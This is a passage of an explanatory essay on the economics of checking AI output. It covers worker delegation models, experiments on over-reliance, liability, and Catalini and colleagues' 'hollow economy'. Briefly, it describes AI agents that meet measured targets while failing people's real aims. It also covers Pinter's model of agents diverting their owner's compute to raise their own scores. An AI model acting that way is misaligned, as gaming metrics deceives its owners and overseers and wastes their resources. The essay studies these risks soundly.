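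| Worker's choice | Effort | AI errors found | Tasks that succeed | Worth to worker | Worth to institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | – | 75% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Delegate, α = 0.10 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegate, α = 0.30 | 0.49 | 23% | 71% | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| Delegate, α = 0.50 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | 3.55 | 7.34 |

The institution gains from giving her AI only if α exceeds about 0.37. Below about 0.24, it would prefer her to work by hand even if she checked every output with full effort. (The published formula for the best effort lacks a factor of 2 that the detection function requires, so the table uses the function itself.)

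### Small differences in skill, abrupt changes in behaviour

In this model, delegating any task brings the worker the same expected gain or loss, so she does best to delegate all her tasks or none, much as Deming's factory inspects all its parts or none. A small difference in ability can therefore switch her between delegating everything and delegating nothing.

Two workers can each do a task by hand at a cost of 1, but they differ slightly in checking ability, α. The first, with α = 0.35, does everything by hand. The second, with α = 0.36, delegates everything and checks with an effort of 0.76, because this is worth 3.52 to her, compared with 3.50 for working by hand. The institution gets 7.20 per task from the first worker and 7.05 from the second, so it is slightly worse off with the better checker.

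The drop is much larger among poor checkers, who switch straight from working by hand to delegating without a check. With α = 0.10, a worker whose cost by hand is 1.3 does the task herself, which is worth 7.11 to the institution. If her cost is 1.5, she delegates it without a check, which is worth 4.90. An institution that tracked only the average cost of its workers' time would have no warning of the drop.

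Real workers probably switch more gradually, since their tasks differ. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the square of the share delegated, the switch is smoother and some workers delegate only part of their work, though some of them still delegate more than is good for the institution.

### Why a better AI model can lower quality

If the worker's gains, losses and costs matched the institution's, access to AI could never make the institution worse off. Huang and colleagues examine several remedies for a mismatch.

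Buying a more accurate AI model helps the institution when workers already delegate. If the model's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the value of unchecked delegation to the institution rises from 4.9 to 6.2. But the same improvement can hurt when the worker is a poor checker whose cost of working by hand is 1. At 65% she works by hand, which is worth 7.2 to the institution. At 70% she delegates without checking, and the institution gets 6.2. At any success rate between about 68% and 74%, she prefers to delegate without checking, but the institution would be better off if she worked by hand.

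A bonus for success also has mixed effects. Suppose the institution pays the worker 1 from its own gain whenever a task succeeds. A poor checker whose cost of working by hand is 1.45 then goes back to doing so, and the institution gets 6.3 after paying her, up from 4.9. If her cost is 2.5, she still delegates without checking, and the bonus costs the institution 0.65 per task. Huang and colleagues also let the institution set a separate bonus for each worker. This brings larger gains, but that version of the model assumes that motivated workers produce an extra benefit that grows with the square of the bonus.

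Paying for the checking itself is more direct. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, the worker in the first example starts to check at a skill of 0.14 instead of 0.18. But the institution has to observe the effort, and a record that someone kept a document open for an hour doesn't show that she read it.

Training is the remaining option. Huang and colleagues find that a worker who falls short of a required standard can usually reach it more cheaply by getting better at checking than by getting faster at the task. They assume that a unit of either ability costs the same, but neither ability has a natural unit, so the comparison depends on how the two were scaled.

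### What people do when checking takes effort

The worker in this model skips checks because her own stakes are low. Real people may also skip them because they think the AI is more accurate than it is. Telling them its true error rate would help in the second case but not in the first.

Experiments support the idea that effort and stakes affect whether people check AI output. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes. Participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI, which sometimes gave a wrong answer along with an explanation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that the study measured over-reliance by how often people accepted the wrong answer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) similarly summarises the wider research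 as showing that people rely on AI more when checking it takes more effort. Making people work on a task before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, but takes more effort. Explanations can increase reliance whether or not the AI is right.

Lijo reports that in a field experiment, management consultants who used AI were 25% faster on tasks it handled well. On a task the researchers had chosen because the AI handled it badly, consultants with AI were again faster than those without it, but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo points out that the data can't show why. The consultants may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have reasonably decided that an experiment wasn't worth much checking. An experiment that varied the stakes, or told some participants the true error rate, could distinguish between these explanations.

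*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that giving people a fact-checking tool did not eliminate over-reliance on a chatbot. In its experiment on searching for information, 87% of participants used the tool at least once, and some asked the chatbot to confirm its own answer. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more often if its tone was warm.

Huang and colleagues also work through the results of one clinician from a dataset of clinicians who read chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 when working with AI. The AI alone matched them in 14. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time per case. From these results, they estimate that the clinician detected 9% of the AI's errors, but the estimate rests on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with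 AI. They present it as an illustration of how to fit the model to data.

Lijo's own experiment varied the stated error rate, but used an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked drafts of business briefs, each with nine figures taken from company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the model checked either nearly everything or nearly nothing, and switched close to the rate at which checking became worthwhile. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the stated rate was accurate. People might respond less sharply, but the result shows that understating p is enough to cause over-reliance even in a reviewer that weighs costs sensibly.

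Colleagues' habits may also matter. In simulations for *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), checking collapsed when users could see others using AI output without checking it, and became nearly universal when they could see others checking. Cheaper checks alone didn't reduce the harm. The strength of the simulated users' influence on each other is an assumption.

### Losses that reach later users

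Lijo also gives a simple model of how long a worker should check. Suppose she needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is present, R minutes to repair it, and an error that gets through costs L minutes later on. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of wrong outputs exceeds

κ / (L − R).

With κ = 5, R = 10 and L = 600, this threshold is 0.85%. If the AI's error rate is above that, a worker who checks for the best length of time lets errors through in 0.85% of outputs, whatever the AI's exact rate. A better AI model saves her checking time, but her finished work contains just as many errors until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%. The exact result assumes that she decides in advance how long to check and that her chance of finding a remaining error stays constant.

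If the worker bears only 50 of the 600 minutes lost to an error, the error rate above which checking is worth her time rises to 12.5%. She therefore doesn't check an AI model that is wrong 10% of the time, and the share of tasks with an uncaught error rises from 0.85% to 10%. She saves about 13 minutes per task, but the total time taken by checking, repairs and later losses, including other people's time, rises from 18 minutes to 60.

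A manager who measures only how long tasks take would count this as an improvement. Lijo therefore proposes reporting the number of additional errors along with the time saved. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each additional error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with, counting the time of everyone affected. *AI Debt* (2026) lists judges, teachers, reviewers, clients and colleagues among those who end up correcting output that nobody checked.

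The same problem weakens an author's incentive to make work easy to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that each reader of a scientific paper repeats the work of checking it. Suppose an author could spend two hours setting out an argument more clearly and save each of 40 readers 15 minutes. The readers would save ten hours in total, but the author would lose two.

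### The economy-wide version

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this conflict to the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) They arrange all tasks on a scale i from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. In the simplest version, automating task i costs i/K, where K stands for computing power and accumulated knowledge. Verifying the result costs

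wt / S,

where w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is the time until the true result becomes apparent. That can be milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for an investment in a new company. The cost grows with t even if the reading itself is short, because the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known.

Companies automate a task when doing so costs less than the wage, and can afford to verify the output when verification costs less than a set budget. These two conditions divide all tasks into four zones.

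| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify are in the runaway risk zone. Suppose people can afford to verify 40% of all tasks, and the same share of the tasks AI can do cheaply. If AI can cheaply do half of all tasks, the gap is 10 percentage points, but 30% of tasks are in the risk zone. If AI can cheaply do everything, both figures are 60%. The risk zone is the more useful measure because the gap also subtracts tasks that people can verify but AI can't yet do.

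They expect the zone to grow for two further reasons. First, experts learn to judge work by doing it, and AI takes over the routine tasks beginners used to practise on. In the model, experience eventually settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on such tasks or on simulated practice. If that time falls by 80%, so does experience, and verification becomes five times as expensive at the same wage. Second, experts' corrections to an AI's work become training data that helps AI take over more of the work.

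If nothing counteracts these trends, the result is what Catalini and colleagues call a hollow economy. AI agents meet every target that companies measure but fail to do what people wanted, so official output rises while hidden faults accumulate and use up real resources. The alternative is an augmented economy, in which the capacity to verify grows along with the use of AI. This requires tools that make an agent's work easier to inspect, simulated practice for beginners, and rules that make companies pay for the errors they cause.

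### Making companies pay for errors

Liability plays the same role in this model as the worker's own stakes do in the first. Each company chooses how much to spend on verification but bears only part of the loss from its errors. If the cost of verification rises with the square of the effort and each unit of effort prevents the same loss, a company that bears 20% of the loss makes 20% of the effort that would minimize the combined cost of verification and errors. Catalini and colleagues propose strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit trails to raise the company's share of the loss. They expect some AI companies to respond by selling insured results instead of software. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) calls this "liability-as-a-service".

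But making the company liable doesn't by itself change what its employees do. Suppose a failed task in Huang and colleagues' example lost the institution 30 instead of 12. The poor checker whose cost by hand is 2.5 would still delegate without checking, because her own stakes are unchanged. The institution would lose 1.4 per task, whereas it would gain 2.25 if she did the work by hand. It would therefore have a strong reason to forbid AI for that task or reward checking, but liability would change her behavior only if the institution managed to do one of these.

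Liability is harder to enforce when an error takes years to come to light. After ten years, the company may no longer exist, and it may be impossible to show which output caused the loss. Insurance can cover the loss if the company is gone, but insurers need data on how often such errors happen, and those data are scarce because the errors take so long to discover.

### Will checking become cheap too?

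A hollow economy is a concern even if checking gets cheaper, as long as generating gets cheaper faster and companies avoid much of the loss from errors. There is some evidence for the first condition in software, where firms with coding agents wrote 30% more code without completing significantly more work items. Competition makes the second condition worse, because a careful company has higher costs than a careless one and customers may not be able to tell their products apart for years. Catalini and colleagues give the example of an AI-run investment fund that earns steady returns by taking a risk of rare but enormous losses. Its results look excellent until a large loss occurs, and an AI checker that learned from the same market history could overlook the same risk.

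The evidence on lost expertise is weaker. The cited figure is a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the prediction that expertise will be lost, but it doesn't show that today's beginners will be worse at finding errors. Beginners may also learn faster with AI's help.

The opposing view is that AI also reduces the work of checking. The time a person needs to check AI's work depends on what they have to read, although MIT Sloan's press release describes it as fixed by biology. The Lean community certified the 17-million-line formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release, because programs checked the steps and people had to vet only a short statement. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a similar use of AI to translate results from economics into Lean, but people still have to decide whether the translated statements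 are faithful to the paper.

AI can also check work that has no formal proof, as the code reviewers described earlier do. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) presents OSVerify, a set of AI agents that read mathematical proofs and try to reject as many wrong ones as possible while keeping the share of valid proofs they reject below a small limit. The notes recommend using more computing power for verification as generation grows, because false intermediate results otherwise pile up and ruin later work. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) predicts that in business, checking that is difficult only because nobody has built the tools for it should become less of an obstacle as those tools improve.

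Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Catalini and colleagues count any check that a program can perform, such as a unit test, as part of doing the task. They use "verification" only for checking that still needs a person, so by definition automation can't make it cheap, though it can greatly reduce its share of all checking. Their model doesn't determine how small that share becomes.

They consider AI that checks other AI, at a cost that falls towards zero as computing power grows. They object that both make the same mistakes, so companies become more confident while undetected errors accumulate. AI judges do share many errors, as an earlier section described. But the size of the penalty in the model is an assumption, and it should depend on the kind of check. Two language models judging the same argument may be fooled in the same way, while a proof checker isn't affected by how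 convincing the argument sounds.

Two other assumptions make the outlook too pessimistic. In the model, only verified AI work adds to production, so an unchecked output that is right adds nothing. In the opening section's example, acting unchecked on an output with a 97% chance of being right was worth 85, more than checking it first. A growing share of unchecked work can mean that AI has become reliable enough to use that way. The model also treats wages inconsistently. It holds the wage fixed when it predicts that lost experience makes verification more expensive, but an extension assumes that wages rise faster than experience. Under that assumption, the same formula implies that a loss of experience would make each check cheaper.

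*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents a model in which spending more on verification doesn't always make people better off. AI agents can divert computing power from their owner's work to a task that only raises their own score, and verification weakens their incentive to do so. Diversion is also partly self-limiting, because the useful work that remains becomes more valuable as agents divert more. If every firm verifies more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and some of the benefit disappears. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification can still make people better off, but companies would have to do this together, because each one ignores the risk that its agents create for the others.

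Whether checking keeps up depends on how fast the number of outputs, the cost of a check and the AI's error rate change. Suppose a team receives 1,000 outputs, 10% of them wrong, and checks 500 at random. It misses 50 errors, or 5% of all outputs. Later it receives 10,000 outputs, and checks cost a fifth as much, so it can check 2,500 with the same budget. If the error rate is still 10%, it misses 750 errors, or 7.5% of outputs. If the error rate has fallen to 1%, it misses 75, or 0.75%. In both cases the share of outputs checked has fallen from 50% to 25%, so that share alone can't show whether an economy is hollow or augmented.

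Experts could measure this better by auditing a random sample of finished work without knowing whether AI produced it or whether anyone checked it. Repeating these audits over several years would show whether more errors are reaching users. The audits would also show how often an AI checker passes errors made by the model it checks, so the penalty could be measured instead of assumed. For tasks whose results take years to appear, the auditors would have to return to old cases, including those that looked successful at the time.

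Audits could also test the effect of liability. If an insurer began charging some companies for errors that their clients find, researchers could compare them with similar companies that don't pay. The incentive models predict that the companies that pay will check more and have fewer errors, provided their employees also have a reason to check. If errors stayed as common despite the extra checking, the main obstacle would be that they are hard to find.
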